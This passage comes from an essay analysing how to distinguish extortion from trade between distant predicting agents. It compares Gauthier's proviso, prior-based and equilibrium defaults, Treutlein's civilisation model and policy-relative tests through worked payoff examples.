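It is not obvious what payoff to give a target that does not exist. Hubin and Lambeth reject measuring how well off someone is in their own absence, because they think any sense one could make of it would be the wrong one. The "no target" column above lists −10 for a world that contains the process but not the target, which leaves this difficulty unaddressed.

That figure makes sense for an agent that cares about the world at large. Hubin and Lambeth observe that the utility of an outcome for a person need not depend on how the outcome affects that person. Such an agent can prefer a universe without the process to one with it, even if the agent exists in neither. However, removing the agent also removes whatever good it does. Suppose the target's own work adds 20 to the value of the world as the target sees it. Without the target, that 20 is lost whether or not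 the process runs. The default falls to −30 in the own-use case and −20 in the other two. Paying, at −4, is better than either, so even the pressure demander counts as a trader. The more good a target does, the more a demander can take from it and still count as trading.

If the target cares only about its own welfare, the process cannot hurt it in a world where it does not exist. Its default in all three cases is therefore v, the value one assigns to its not existing. All three demands are extortion if v is above −4 and trade if v is below −4, so the demander's conduct does not affect the classification. Setting v at 0 would not be neutral, because 0 stands for a world in which the target exists and nobody runs the process.

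One can fix this by taking only the demander's act from the imagined world and using it in the real one. Let a* be what the demander would do if there were no target, and let t₀ be the target's fixed action, as before. The default is then T(t₀, a*), the payoff the real target would get from that act.

| How one scores the default | Own-use | Pressure | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| World without the target, scored by what the target values in it, if its own work adds nothing | −10 | 0 | 0 |
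| The same, if its own work adds 20 | −30 | −20 | −20 |
| World without the target, scored by the target's own welfare | v | v | v |
| Demander's act put back into the real world | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The repaired test gives the intuitive verdict for both kinds of agent. But we again have to choose t₀, and the test is now nearly the same as asking what the demander would do to a rock. It also has the same problem with kindness. The man who charges his elderly neighbour for carrying her shopping still counts as a trader, because without her there would be no bags to carry.

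### Gauthier's starting position

Moral philosophers had already used both counterfactuals. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to derive morality from a bargain between rational people who each pursue their own interests. The bargain needs a starting position, and Gauthier rejected both the threat point and the distribution people would reach by preying on each other and defending themselves. He argued that the starting position must exclude gains that people make by worsening the situation of others. He adapted this constraint, which he called the proviso, from John Locke's condition that anyone who takes land from the commons must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

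The base point for measuring both the gain and the loss is "the absence of the other party to the interaction", as quoted in *Right constraints?* (Lehning 1990). Hubin and Lambeth explain that the harm I do you is measured against how you would fare without me, and my gain against how I would fare without you. Gauthier thus avoids the problem of the missing target, because nobody has to be scored in a world that does not contain them.

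He illustrates the proviso with a fisherman who dumps waste in a river and kills many of the fish downstream. Another fisherman downstream is worse off than he would be without the polluter. But the polluter gains no more from dumping than he would if nobody lived downstream. The proviso allows the dumping because he does harm without taking advantage of anyone.

The own-use demander resembles this polluter. If the target refuses and the process runs, the target gets −10 instead of 0, but the demander gets 3, the same as it would get without a target. The spite demander also gets 3, but it would get 0 without a target, so it profits from the harm and violates the proviso. Comparing the outcome with what each agent would get without the other can therefore distinguish spite from own-use when the demander carries out its threat. The pressure demander loses by carrying out its threat but profits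 if the threat succeeds. It then gets 6 and the target gets −4, whereas each would get 0 without the other.

However, the proviso seems too strict about payments. An own-use demander that stops its process for a fee gets 6 instead of 3 and leaves the target at −4 instead of 0. Read literally, the proviso prohibits this deal, even though it permits the pollution and both parties prefer the deal to the pollution. The natural reply is that Gauthier meant the proviso to settle where bargaining starts, and the fee is part of the bargain that follows. On this reading, the own-use demander starts from (−10, 3), both parties gain from the fee, and the demand is trade. The spite demander may not start from (−10, 3), and the pressure demander would have no reason to run its process except as a threat, so their demands are extortion.

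Torek (1994) found a weakness in measuring a party's gains against what it would have if the other party were absent. *Liberties, Not Rights* considers a world of two people in which a scarce good falls from the sky onto each of them. Gauthier thinks that each should keep what falls on them. Torek replies that if one person were absent, her share would have landed on the ground, and the other would have found and used it. If he takes her share, he therefore gets only what he would have had without her. By the same measure, a demander who threatens to take a windfall unless the target hands over half would be offering a trade, since he would have taken all of it if the target did not exist. The measure therefore does not protect what the target merely happens to have, though it does protect what the target has made, such as a farmer's crop, which would not exist without the farmer.

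It is also unclear why a demander would accept the proviso. According to Torek, Gauthier considers the proviso rational only for people who expect to benefit from cooperating with each other. Gauthier also warns that giving in to a coercive starting position would invite others to prey on people before bargaining with them. Two isolated predictors have no others to invite, and a demander that expects to gain more from threats than from cooperation has no reason yet to give up threats.

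### Taking away the contact

In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) describes Gauthier's baseline as what would happen if the negotiators had never met, and argues that the right comparison is with what would happen if they reached no agreement. These two baselines can classify the pressure demander's demand differently. If the demander never meets the target, it leaves the process off, so the default is 0 and the demand is extortion. If they meet and "no agreement" means that the target refuses the demand, the demander runs the process, so the default is −10 and the same demand is trade. If "no agreement" instead means that no deal is possible, and the demander knows this, it has nothing to gain from a threat and leaves the process off, so the default is 0 again.

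Even with human beings, one has to decide when deals become impossible. Another reply to Armstrong described a photographer who hangs around places where couples conduct affairs, because he can sell the pictures back to them. If he lost the ability to sell a picture after taking it, he would still have it and might publish it, but if he had never been able to sell any, he would have spent his afternoons somewhere else. The reply also described photographers who happen to work in such areas and don't plan to extort anyone, but who would have changed jobs without the sales.

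Two people might never have met if they had taken different trains, but agents that predict each other from a distance have no comparable event to remove. "No contact" could reasonably mean either that the demander has no model of the target or that the target has no model of the demander. If the demander has no model of the target, it doesn't know the target exists. The spite demander then has nobody in mind to hurt and leaves the process off, so its demand counts as extortion. If the target has no model of the demander, the demander still knows about the target. The pressure demander gives up, because it can see that a target that never thinks about it will never pay. But the spite demander still knows that the target would hate the process, so it runs it, and its demand counts as trade.

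The process might also be a form of contact. Nozick's drop-dead condition covers both a person who does not exist and a person who exists "without having anything to do with me". An own-use demander whose process ruins something the target values arguably has something to do with the target, even though no signal passes between them. Removing that connection too would remove the process, so the default would be 0 and the own-use demand would become extortion.

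Whichever meaning one picks, removing a prediction requires changing an agent. For example, an own-use demander might use the same forecasting system to model distant minds and to run its factory. Without that system, it would not predict the target, but its factory might not work either. The default would then be 0 only because removing the prediction had also disabled the factory.

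## Can prior beliefs or equilibrium play supply the default?

Under every baseline so far, the target imagines a world that differs from the real one, either in what the demander believes or in who exists. A target could instead compare its payoff from complying with how well off it expected to be before it considered the demand. This is the prior-based baseline. In probability theory, a prior is a belief that someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account.

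The idea builds on the workaround from Nesov's 2010 discussion, where the commenter ShardPhoenix proposed asking whether the communication is a good or a bad surprise. The target compares its prospects just before and just after a demand arrives. It held both expectations, so it doesn't have to assume anything false. An acausal demand never arrives, but the target can still compare what it expected before it worked out the demander's policy with what it expects afterwards.

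### The 0.4 threshold

In all three numerical cases, the target loses 4 by paying and 10 if it refuses and the demander runs the process. Suppose that, before considering the demand, the target thinks the process will run with probability p, and that otherwise nothing will happen. Its expected payoff is then

d = p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p.

Paying beats this default if −4 > −10p, so the demand counts as trade when p is above 0.4 and as extortion when p is below it. If the target thought the process had a 30% chance of running, it expected to lose 3, so paying 4 leaves it 1 worse off than it expected. At 50%, it expected to lose 5, so paying 4 leaves it 1 better off.

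The threshold is the payment divided by the harm. If the harm to the target were 100 instead of 10, a payment of 4 would count as trade whenever p was above 0.04. The size of the threatened harm therefore affects the classification here, although it doesn't when the target knows the default. A demander with a very destructive process can count as a trader even if the target thought the process was unlikely to run.

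The demander's motive affects the classification only if the target already knew about it. A pessimistic target with p at 0.9 classifies the pressure demander as a trader, even though that demander would not have run the process without hope of payment. A trusting target with p at 0.1 classifies the own-use demander as an extortioner, even though that demander would have run the process anyway.

### Bad news and bad treatment

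A driver takes her car in for an oil change, and the mechanic finds that her brakes are failing and offers to fix them for $400. This is a bad surprise, since she expected to spend much less, but the mechanic is not extorting her. She can see this by considering the offer separately from the news about her brakes. Learning that they are failing is bad news, but once she knows that, the offer to fix them for $400 is good news.

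An acausal target can do the same. It first works out what the demander will do for its own reasons, and then considers that the demander will act differently in return for payment. But after the first step, p is 1 for the own-use demander and 0 for the pressure demander, so the default is the non-responsive baseline again and no longer depends on the target's earlier expectations.

Extortion that the target expects causes the opposite error. Suppose a woman opens a shop on a street where a gang collects $50 a week from everybody, and she has budgeted for it. When the collector asks for $50, she is no worse off than she expected. If he asks for $40, she is better off than she expected, so he counts as a trader under the prior-based baseline.

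This holds for any demand that the target was certain to face. If it thought it would refuse with probability q and pay otherwise, it expected

−10q − 4(1 − q) = −4 − 6q,

which is never better than −4. Paying therefore can't leave it worse off than it expected, even if the demander is the pressure demander. If the target thought it had only some chance m of facing the demand, and was equally likely to pay or refuse, it expected −7m. The demand then counts as trade once m is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The more common extortion is, the less of it this baseline can detect.

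To avoid this, the target has to leave expected demands out of its prior. It can let p be the chance that the demander would run the process if no deal were possible, which is the chance that the demander is an own-use or spite demander rather than a pressure demander. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt about motives, but it averages over the demanders the target might be facing. If the target can't distinguish a pressure demander from many own-use demanders, it counts the pressure demander as a trader too.

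### Whose expectations?

The value of p also depends on which agents the target compares the demander with. Suppose that 1,000 distant agents could run the process, and 300 of them would do so for their own benefit. The target then sets p at 0.3, expects to lose 3, and classes the demand as extortion. Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 are heavily industrialised, and 280 of those would run the process for their own benefit. If the target knows that the demander is industrialised and compares it only with other industrialised agents, p rises to 0.7 and the demand becomes a trade. The demander belongs to both groups. If the target keeps narrowing the group until it contains only the demander, p is 0 or 1.

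An insurer faces a similar choice when it decides which drivers to compare a customer with, but it can look for the narrowest group with enough accident records. A distant target has no such records, so it has to estimate how common each kind of agent is by reasoning alone. It also has to decide how much it knew "before" the demand, even though an acausal demand doesn't arrive at any particular time.

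Two careful agents can disagree even if they choose the same group and have the same evidence. Suppose one target starts with p at 0.2 and another with p at 0.5. Each then finds evidence that is twice as likely if the demander would run the process anyway. The first target's odds go from 1:4 to 1:2, so its p becomes 1/3 and it expects to lose 3.33. The second target's odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, so its p becomes 2/3 and it expects to lose 6.67. At a payment of 4, the first sees extortion and the second sees trade. Neither has made a mistake, and they can't settle the disagreement by observing the demander because it is out of reach.

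An own-use demander knows that it will run the process, so it takes the target's default to be −10. But to predict whether the target will class the demand as trade, it needs to know what the target expected, which may be quite different.

### "Too pushy"

A default that both agents could work out from the structure of their situation would be more useful. One such default, from game theory, is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action.

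One participant in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* proposed a definition that uses equilibrium play as the default. In a two-player game with a single Nash equilibrium, player 1 makes a credible threat of the form "if you do X then I'll do Y". Player 2 has made no commitments and responds as well as it can. Player 1 has been "too pushy" if player 1 ends up better off, and player 2 worse off, than in the equilibrium.

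The participant's example was a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1 can also set off a nuclear bomb that kills everyone. Say that the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. The bomb doesn't change the equilibrium, in which both defect, because player 1 would never want to use it. But player 1 can threaten to use it unless player 2 cooperates, and then defect. Player 1's payoff rises from 1 to 5 and player 2's falls from 1 to 0, so player 1 is too pushy. If player 1 also promised to cooperate, both would get 3, and the same threat would pass the test.

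For the three numerical cases, suppose that payoffs add up, so that paying lowers the target's payoff by 4 whether or not the process runs. The target is then always better off not paying, and the demander runs the process only if it gains from running it. The equilibrium is (−10, 3) for own-use and spite and (0, 0) for pressure, so only the pressure demander is too pushy. The non-responsive baseline gives the same results, but using the equilibrium also settles Will Sawin's question about what counts as not responding, because the target's fixed action is the one it plays in equilibrium.

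If one extends the definition to many players, laws against theft look less like extortion with equilibrium play as the default than under the non-responsive baseline. Suppose each citizen gains 2 by stealing and loses 5 when robbed. In equilibrium everyone steals, and each ends up at −3. If a law takes 1 from each citizen and stops all theft, each ends up at −1, so even a would-be thief is better off than in the equilibrium. The exception is a citizen too strong for anyone to rob, who would get 2 without the law and −1 with it.

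That citizen could also sell the others a promise not to steal from them, and this would count as trade. Gauthier rejected this kind of starting position. An equilibrium default rules out harm that the demander would inflict only as a threat, but it still includes any harm that the demander would gain from inflicting anyway.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

The participant who proposed the definition had "no idea" how to apply it to games with several equilibria, such as bargaining games. One such game is the haggle over a chicken, which the seller values at $2 and the buyer at $8. Suppose each names a price in secret, and they trade only if the prices match. Any price between $2 and $8 is then an equilibrium, because if one side names it, the other does best to name it too. A seller who insists on $5 is too pushy if the default price is $3, but generous if it is $6.

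The siblings who both want to leave for Olympos have the same problem. In two equilibria, one sibling leaves and gets 15, while the other stays and gets 10. In a third, each sibling stays with probability one half and gets 10 on average. The outcome that many people would call fair, in which both stay, is not an equilibrium.

Larks had noticed something similar in firefighters' strikes, when the union and city hall accuse each other of endangering the public. Sawin compared this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If people assume that both should give way, either one can accuse the other of blackmail for not doing so, and both accusations are right if neither gives way.

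### Treutlein's model of distant civilisations

Treutlein avoids the problem of several equilibria with an assumption about what distant agents value. In his model, each player is a civilisation in its own causally separate universe. Each has a type, which specifies its values and what it can do. The civilisations all know how many of them there are and have a common prior, a probability distribution over the types they might have. Each knows its own type and uses it to update its beliefs about the others.

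The important assumption is additive separability, which means that a civilisation's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe. Someone who wants to maximise total happiness fits this assumption, but someone who cares about average happiness across all universes doesn't. For a civilisation of type t, the expected utility is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

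Here n is the number of civilisations, u(t′, t) is what a civilisation of type t′ contributes to the goals of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a civilisation of type t assigns to another civilisation being of type t′. The sum is over all types t′.

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type does as well as it can given its beliefs about the others, and treats their actions as independent of its own. A civilisation's action then affects only the first term, so it does best to pursue its own goals at home and ignore the others. Apart from ties, this is the only equilibrium. The siblings don't fit the model because their mother needs only one of them, so the value of one sibling staying depends on what the other does.

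In one of Treutlein's examples, each civilisation is equally likely to be either of two types. It can pursue its own goals, which contributes 3 to its own type and nothing to the other, or compromise, which contributes 2 to each. With two civilisations, each expects 4.5 if both pursue their own goals (3 from itself, and an even chance of 3 from the other) and 4 if both compromise. With ten, each expects 16.5 if all pursue their own goals and 20 if all compromise. When there are very many, compromise is better than the default of pursuing their own goals if the chance that another civilisation shares one's type is below 2/3. As with the threshold of 0.4, whether the proposal is a gain depends on what one believes about which other agents exist.

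The equilibrium describes agents whose decisions are independent, whereas acausal demands work only because decisions are linked. Treutlein therefore also considers dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that accounts for these links. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a belief about everyone's actions, and every action they might take is at least as good as the alternatives, given what taking it would indicate about the others. But there are far too many dependency equilibria to supply a default, since Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is one. Getting a unique default requires asking what the agents would do if their decisions were independent, which is another way of imagining that they have no contact.

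### The threat point

In 1953, John Nash proposed a different disagreement point. Each player first chooses what it will do if talks fail, knowing that the Nash bargaining solution will then start from the result. The equilibrium of this preliminary game sets the disagreement point. Nash also derived the solution from axioms. One of them is that a player can't gain by having fewer strategies available, so being able to harm the other player never weakens a player's bargaining position.

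Treutlein gives an example that is essentially a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can also punish the other. With the punisher as the demander, and the target's payoff first, the payoffs are:

| | Demander cooperates | Demander defects | Demander punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cooperates | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Target defects | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

The only equilibrium is mutual defection, at (3, 3). If bargaining starts there, the Nash solution is for both to cooperate and get 4 each. But the demander can do better by planning to punish if talks fail. Punishing would lower its own payoff by 1 from the equilibrium and the target's by 6, much as the pressure demander accepts a small loss to inflict a large one. The threat point is then (−3, 2), and the Nash solution from there is (2.5, 4.75). In that solution, the target always cooperates, while the demander cooperates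 a quarter of the time and defects otherwise.

The target ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get in equilibrium with no agreement. This is extortion if the default is equilibrium play, but a trade that gains the target 5.5 if the default is the threat point. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the comparison with the threat point makes extortion look like bargaining over gains from trade. The Nash solution never leaves anyone below the disagreement point, so if that point already includes the threats, no bargain reached from it can count as extortion.

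The three numerical cases show the difference:

| Case | Target's equilibrium default | Verdict on paying 4 | Target's default at the threat point | Verdict on paying 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-use | −10 | Trade | −10 | Trade |
| Pressure | 0 | Extortion | −10 | Trade |
| Spite | −10 | Trade | −10 | Trade |

Besides objecting to coercion, Treutlein notes that the threat point assumes players can commit to actions they would not want to carry out. He suspects that threats matter even less between civilisations that never actually bargain. Yet he proves that the Nash solution from the threat point is a dependency equilibrium. Agents could therefore hold beliefs about each other that make it rational for each to play its part in the coerced outcome, so the case for the equilibrium default has to rest on something other than consistency.

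### Why the equilibrium default can be unstable

The equilibrium default has a different weakness when there are more than two agents. Treutlein describes three players, here called A, B and C. A and B can each pursue their own goals, a goal they share with each other, or a plan that also benefits C. C has only one sensible action, which contributes 5 to its own goals. If A and B make the same choice, the totals are:

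| What A and B both do | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their own goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Follow the plan that also benefits C | 6 | 6 | 17 |

In equilibrium, A and B pursue their own goals. All three players prefer the plan in the last row to this, but A and B would rather leave C out and get 8 each. Any agreement that gives C at least its equilibrium payoff of 15 leaves A and B with at most about 6.3 each on average, so they have no reason to accept it. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the equilibrium as the default.

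The choice of default also matters for telling extortion from trade. A and B don't need to threaten C, because they hurt it just by cooperating with each other. If C could transfer utility to them one for one, it would have to give each of them at least 3 to keep them working separately, which would leave it with at most 9. C is a victim of extortion if the default is the equilibrium, in which it gets 15, but it has made a good trade if the default is the 5 it would get if A and B cooperated without it.

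Treutlein suggests an alternative default that allows for such alliances but not for threats. Each player assumes that it will do the best it can for itself, and that the others might join any group and follow any plan that is efficient for that group, meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. Its default is what it gets if the others choose the efficient plans that are worst for it. An efficient plan can neglect an outsider, but a group gains nothing from an act whose only effects are to hurt the outsider and leave its own members worse off. In the two-agent cases, the target's defaults are the same as in equilibrium. In the three-player example, C's default falls from 15 to 5, while A's and B's stay at 5.

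He offers this as a default that leads to stable agreements, but the agreement in his example isn't stable. With (5, 5, 5) as the default, the Nash solution gives A and B 7 each and C 11, but A and B could still get 8 each without C. In another of his three-player examples, the alternative default equals the equilibrium, which gives each player 3. The Nash solution gives two of the players about 4.33 each, although they could get 5 each by themselves. The alternative default removes the promise of 15 to C, which A and B had no reason to keep, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep the agreement that replaces it.

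### What the common prior hides

Agents with a common prior can still end up with different beliefs. In the example of civilisations that can compromise, suppose that a third of them are type 1 and two thirds are type 2, and that civilisations are somewhat more likely to share a type than they would be by chance. A type 1 civilisation might then think another civilisation has a 1/2 chance of sharing its type, while a type 2 civilisation puts this chance at 3/4. If there are very many civilisations, type 1 expects an average of 1.5 from each of the others by default, and type 2 expects 2.25. A compromise worth 2 is therefore a gain for type 1 and a loss for type 2.

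With a common prior, both types can work out that the compromise would benefit type 1 but leave type 2 below its default. Without one, type 1 might assume that type 2 also thinks the chance is 1/2, and propose the compromise in good faith as a trade that benefits both. Type 2 would see that the proposal leaves it worse off than its default, and might well take it for extortion.

The same goes for the payment of 4. A demander that knows the target's p is 0.5 can work out that the target expected to lose 5, and that any demand below 5 will count as trade. If it only assumes that p is 0.5, and the real figure is 0.3, its demand for 4 will look like extortion. Agents on different worlds have evolved or developed separately and have never compared priors, so it is hard to see why their priors should match.

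Treutlein calls the assumption unrealistic, at least for humans who try to cooperate in this way. He says that dropping it might reduce the gains from trade further or "completely break the analysis". He mentions two ways to relax it. One is to give each agent its own prior, as John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games with incomplete information allows. The other is to weaken common knowledge so that everyone is, say, at least 90% confident of a fact, at least 90% confident that everyone else is, and so on. This allows for small doubts, but the agents still have to agree on a great deal.

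Even without a common prior, agents can agree on part of the equilibrium default. When utilities are additive, each type's equilibrium action depends only on its own values and options, so they can agree that an own-use demander would run its process and that a pressure demander would not. If they know which type they are dealing with, they can also agree on the default. Otherwise, the target's default is again −10p, and agents with different values of p can disagree about whether a demand for 4 is extortion, even if they agree about what every type would do.

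## Can the target's own policy replace the default?

Christiano suggested replacing the default outcome with a comparison of two policies the target could have. A proposal is extortion if the target does better when others know it will refuse, and trade if it does better when others know it will accept. He thought this was the most promising way to reach a formal distinction. Nesov worried that a definition of this kind only restates the decision it is meant to guide, but the target can at least calculate which policy does better.

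For one demander that predicts the target perfectly, the calculation is short:

| Case | Target's payoff if the demander expects payment | Target's payoff if the demander expects refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-use | −4 | −10 | Trade |
| Pressure | −4 | 0 | Extortion |
| Spite | −4 | −10 | Trade |

The policy-relative test gives the same verdicts as the non-responsive baseline, because a demander that is sure of refusal acts as it would towards a target that could not respond. However, it better handles the automated rock, the car buyer who answers every threat of green paint by offering an extra £10. Under this test he counts as a known payer. He pays £110 for a black car, while a known refuser pays £100, so the builder's demand is extortion.

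The target still has to decide which refusing policy to compare the demand with. In the own-use case, a payment of 4 is worth 6 to the demander. If smaller payments are worth proportionally less, the demander would accept any payment above 2, because it gives up only 3 by leaving its process off. The target loses 10 if it never pays, 4 if it pays 4 on demand, and only 2.1 if the demander knows it will pay 2.1 and no more. The demand for 4 is therefore a trade compared with never paying, but extortion compared with paying at most 2.1.

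Kingreaper pointed out in a comment on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* that in an ordinary market, a buyer who accepts only extremely favourable terms will drive sellers to other customers, just as someone who refuses threats drives threateners to other victims. The buyer is sorry to lose the seller, whereas the victim is glad to lose the threatener. But if an own-use demander's process affects only one target, the demander can't take its offer elsewhere, so this difference doesn't help two isolated agents tell extortion from trade.

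### A mixture of demanders

A policy has to cover all the demanders a target might face. Suppose a share q are own-use demanders, the rest are pressure demanders, and all of them predict the target perfectly.

| Target's policy | Against own-use | Against pressure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Always refuse | −10 | 0 | −10q |
| Pay only own-use demanders | −4 | 0 | −4q |

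Refusing everyone beats paying everyone when q is below 0.4, the same threshold as for the prior-based baseline. A target that can tell the two kinds of demander apart does better than either blanket policy whenever it faces some of each. Its advantage is largest when q is 0.4, where it loses 1.6 on average and a target following either blanket policy loses 4.

If q is 0.5, a target that can't tell the demanders apart does better to pay them all. Pressure demanders then count as traders, as they can under the prior-based baseline. That would be a serious fault if q were fixed, but a policy of paying also affects how many pressure demanders there are.

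Silas Barta, another participant in the thread, based his definition on what the target's cooperation encourages others to do. If he cooperates with blackmailers, they spend more effort digging up dirt on him or kidnapping people he loves, while traders he cooperates with spend more effort acquiring things he might want to buy. He thought the two situations were otherwise equivalent, and that the difference depends on what the target wants the other party to do rather than on any baseline.

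Suppose a target faces five own-use demanders and five pressure demanders. Paying them all costs 40 and refusing them all costs 50, so it should pay. But if its reputation for paying attracts ten more pressure demanders, paying costs 80, while refusing still costs 50. With five own-use demanders, paying everyone is better only if there are at most seven pressure demanders.

Barta compared giving in to blackmail with taking an addictive drug. An addict would most like not to be addicted. Given the addiction, he would rather take the drug than go without, but taking it today keeps him addicted tomorrow. The sense that something is blackmail corresponds to whatever makes him go without anyway. If addiction were a good state to be in, he would not need this resistance, and taking the drug would feel like trade. Will Sawin objected that a blackmailer can also try to threaten someone whose preferences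 are perfectly consistent over time, such as someone with only one secret worth keeping. The analogy fits repeated demands well, but an acausal demand may be the only one the target ever faces.

### Making one's own situation less likely

Nesov agreed with Barta that the target should care about situations it is not in. His own definition, offered as a "current guess", was that someone is being blackmailed when it makes sense to accept a loss in the actual situation to make that situation less probable and better alternatives more probable.

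He contrasted this with counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks for a small payment if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives a large prize to anyone who would have paid on tails. Someone who pays on tails accepts a loss to make the heads outcome better, whereas a blackmail victim who refuses accepts a loss to make the situation without blackmail more likely.

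A target that refuses the pressure demander gets −10 instead of −4 when it faces the demand, so it loses 6. But refusing also makes the demand less likely and makes it more likely that nothing happens, which is worth 0. Refusing the own-use demander also loses 6, but the alternative it makes more likely is that the process runs, which is worth −10. Nesov's definition therefore classes the first demand as blackmail but not the second.

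Armstrong objected that this definition also fits the blackmailer. Someone who threatens to set off a bomb accepts a terrible loss if the victim refuses, in order to make refusal less likely. He thought the definition would fit many ordinary negotiations too.

Nesov replied that the blackmailer can decide not to blackmail, regardless of what the victim would do, and so can change how good the alternatives are, while the victim can only change how likely they are. In the pressure case, the demander chooses whether to run the process, both when the target would pay and when it would refuse. The target can't change what it gets if the demander leaves it alone, which is 0.

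The reply works for this simple game, but many victims have more options. A country under nuclear threat can threaten to retaliate, which changes how good the alternatives are for both sides. It might then no longer count as a victim by Nesov's criterion. Armstrong asked for a small worked model that was certainly blackmail under the definition, to compare with other cases. Nesov answered that simple blackmail was such a case and that larger games were the difficult ones, which did not settle Armstrong's point about negotiations.

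### When predictions go wrong

Refusing makes a demand less likely only if the demander can predict the refusal. Suppose a pressure demander misreads the target's policy with probability e, makes its demand only if it expects payment, and carries out the threat if the target then refuses. A refuser suffers only when the demander mistakes it for a payer, so it expects −10e. A payer escapes when the demander mistakes it for a refuser, so it expects −4(1 − e). Refusing is better if

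10e < 4(1 − e),

which means that e is below 2/7, or about 0.29. If the demander makes more mistakes than that, the target does better to pay, and the demand counts as trade. At e = 0.5 the demander is only guessing, and the target can no more discourage it than a walker can discourage rain.

In general, the threshold is the payment divided by the sum of the payment and the harm. A small demand backed by a threat of large harm is therefore worth refusing only if the demander is a very good predictor.

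*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a similar example. A blackmailer wants $1,000 from an agent called Fiona. If she is the kind of agent that pays, she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If she is the kind that refuses, the blackmailer writes to her by mistake 0.09% of the time and she loses $900 on average, which implies a threatened harm of $1 million. She therefore refuses, even after getting the letter and knowing that the blackmailer predicted wrongly. If the error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost her more than $1,000 on average, and she would pay.

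Both calculations assume that the blackmailer finds out whether it has been paid. A distant demander never does, so it has to act on its forecast alone. It might also have a fixed policy of running the process whenever it forecasts refusal, although this costs it 1. The results are different for each kind of pressure demander:

| Pressure demander | If the target pays | If the target refuses | Refusing is better when |
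|---|---|---|---|
| Demands only if it forecasts payment, then sees whether the target paid | −4(1 − e) | −10e | e is below 2/7 |
| Never sees whether the target paid, and never gains by running the process | −4 | 0 | Always |
| Never sees whether the target paid, and runs the process if it forecasts refusal | −4 − 10e | −10(1 − e) | e is above 0.3 |

The demander in the second row leaves the process off if it forecasts payment, because it believes it has what it wants, and also if it forecasts refusal, because it has nothing to gain. The target therefore has no reason to pay it. An acausal threat from a pressure demander gives the target a reason to pay only if the demander follows the policy in the third row. If that policy is already fixed and the forecasts are good, the target does better by paying, so the policy-relative test classifies the clearest case of extortion as trade.

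The verdict changes back if the demander chooses its policy by predicting the target. If the target refuses whatever the demander's policy is, the demander has no reason to adopt the policy in the third row, since it would lose 1 and gain nothing. The target would then get 0. The test therefore depends on which agent adapts to the other, and two agents that have never interacted have no shared clock to establish whose policy came first. Christiano considered this problem of "logically prior commitments" harder than that of demanders who lie about what they would otherwise have done.

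Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor benefits because it can make a commitment that the better predictor will see and have to work around. The essay also suggests that a target that uses updateless decision theory might ignore evidence that makes a threat more credible. An updateless agent picks its policy before taking its observations into account (*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, 2015). If the demander knows the target reasons this way, the demander gains nothing by committing first, but it could reason the same way about the target's refusal.

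### Who else is watching

Other targets can reverse the policy-relative test's result even when every prediction is perfect. Suppose Armstrong's extortioner with twenty victims has the pressure demander's payoffs. If nineteen victims pay only because they see it punish refusal, the twentieth gets −10 by refusing and −4 by paying. Applied to that victim alone, the test classes the demand as trade.

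Armstrong's own test for extortion gives the opposite answer. In a comment on *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he called a demand extortion if the demander would still want to threaten a target that it knew would refuse and force it to carry out the threat at a loss. The twentieth victim's demander meets this condition because it wants to deter the other nineteen from refusing, which is also why refusal is useless for the twentieth.

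Applying the policy-relative test to all twenty victims resolves the conflict. If everyone refuses and the extortioner foresees this, it leaves the process off and each victim gets 0 instead of −4. It doesn't even take all of them. With n refusers, the extortioner collects 6 from each of the others and spends 1 on punishing each refuser, so its total is

6(20 − n) − n = 120 − 7n.

It still gains 1 if seventeen refuse, but loses 6 if eighteen do. Refusing alone is therefore futile, because everyone is freed only once eighteen refuse.

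This may matter more for distant agents than for shopkeepers on the same street. If the twenty targets reason in the same way, each can treat its decision as evidence of what the other nineteen will decide, and so choose as if it were choosing for all of them. Targets that reason differently can't do this, so each has to respond to the demander on its own.

When many demanders face a single target, the target has more reason to refuse, because refusing one demander discourages the others. Armstrong's example is a government that will not negotiate with terrorists. The terrorists have no other governments to impress, while the government has many other potential terrorists to discourage. Suppose twenty pressure demanders approach one target in turn, and paying them all would lose the target 80. It would lose less by refusing, even if the first seven demanders carried out their threats, at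 a total loss of 70, before the rest gave up. Armstrong found it harder to say what happens with many demanders and many targets, since each side has a reputation to defend and several patterns of behaviour could be stable.

Reputation can help or hurt the demander too. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat shows that the demander is uncooperative, which may lose it future trade, but it can also make others fear the demander, as they fear the mafia or a school bully. The essay says these effects are probably bad for the demander in most cases.

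The essay also considers terrorists who demand $1 million for a captured American journalist. If the United States pays, it encourages other groups to take hostages and loses prestige, so it could lose far more than $1 million. The essay says that of the G8 members that promised not to pay ransoms, only the United States and Britain keep their promise, and suggests that other countries may have less prestige to lose. If so, the same ransom demand could be extortion against one government and trade with another. The policy-relative test measures only how much the target loses by following a policy, so it could classify a kidnapper as a trader, which most people would be reluctant to do.

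### Punishment without a stated threat

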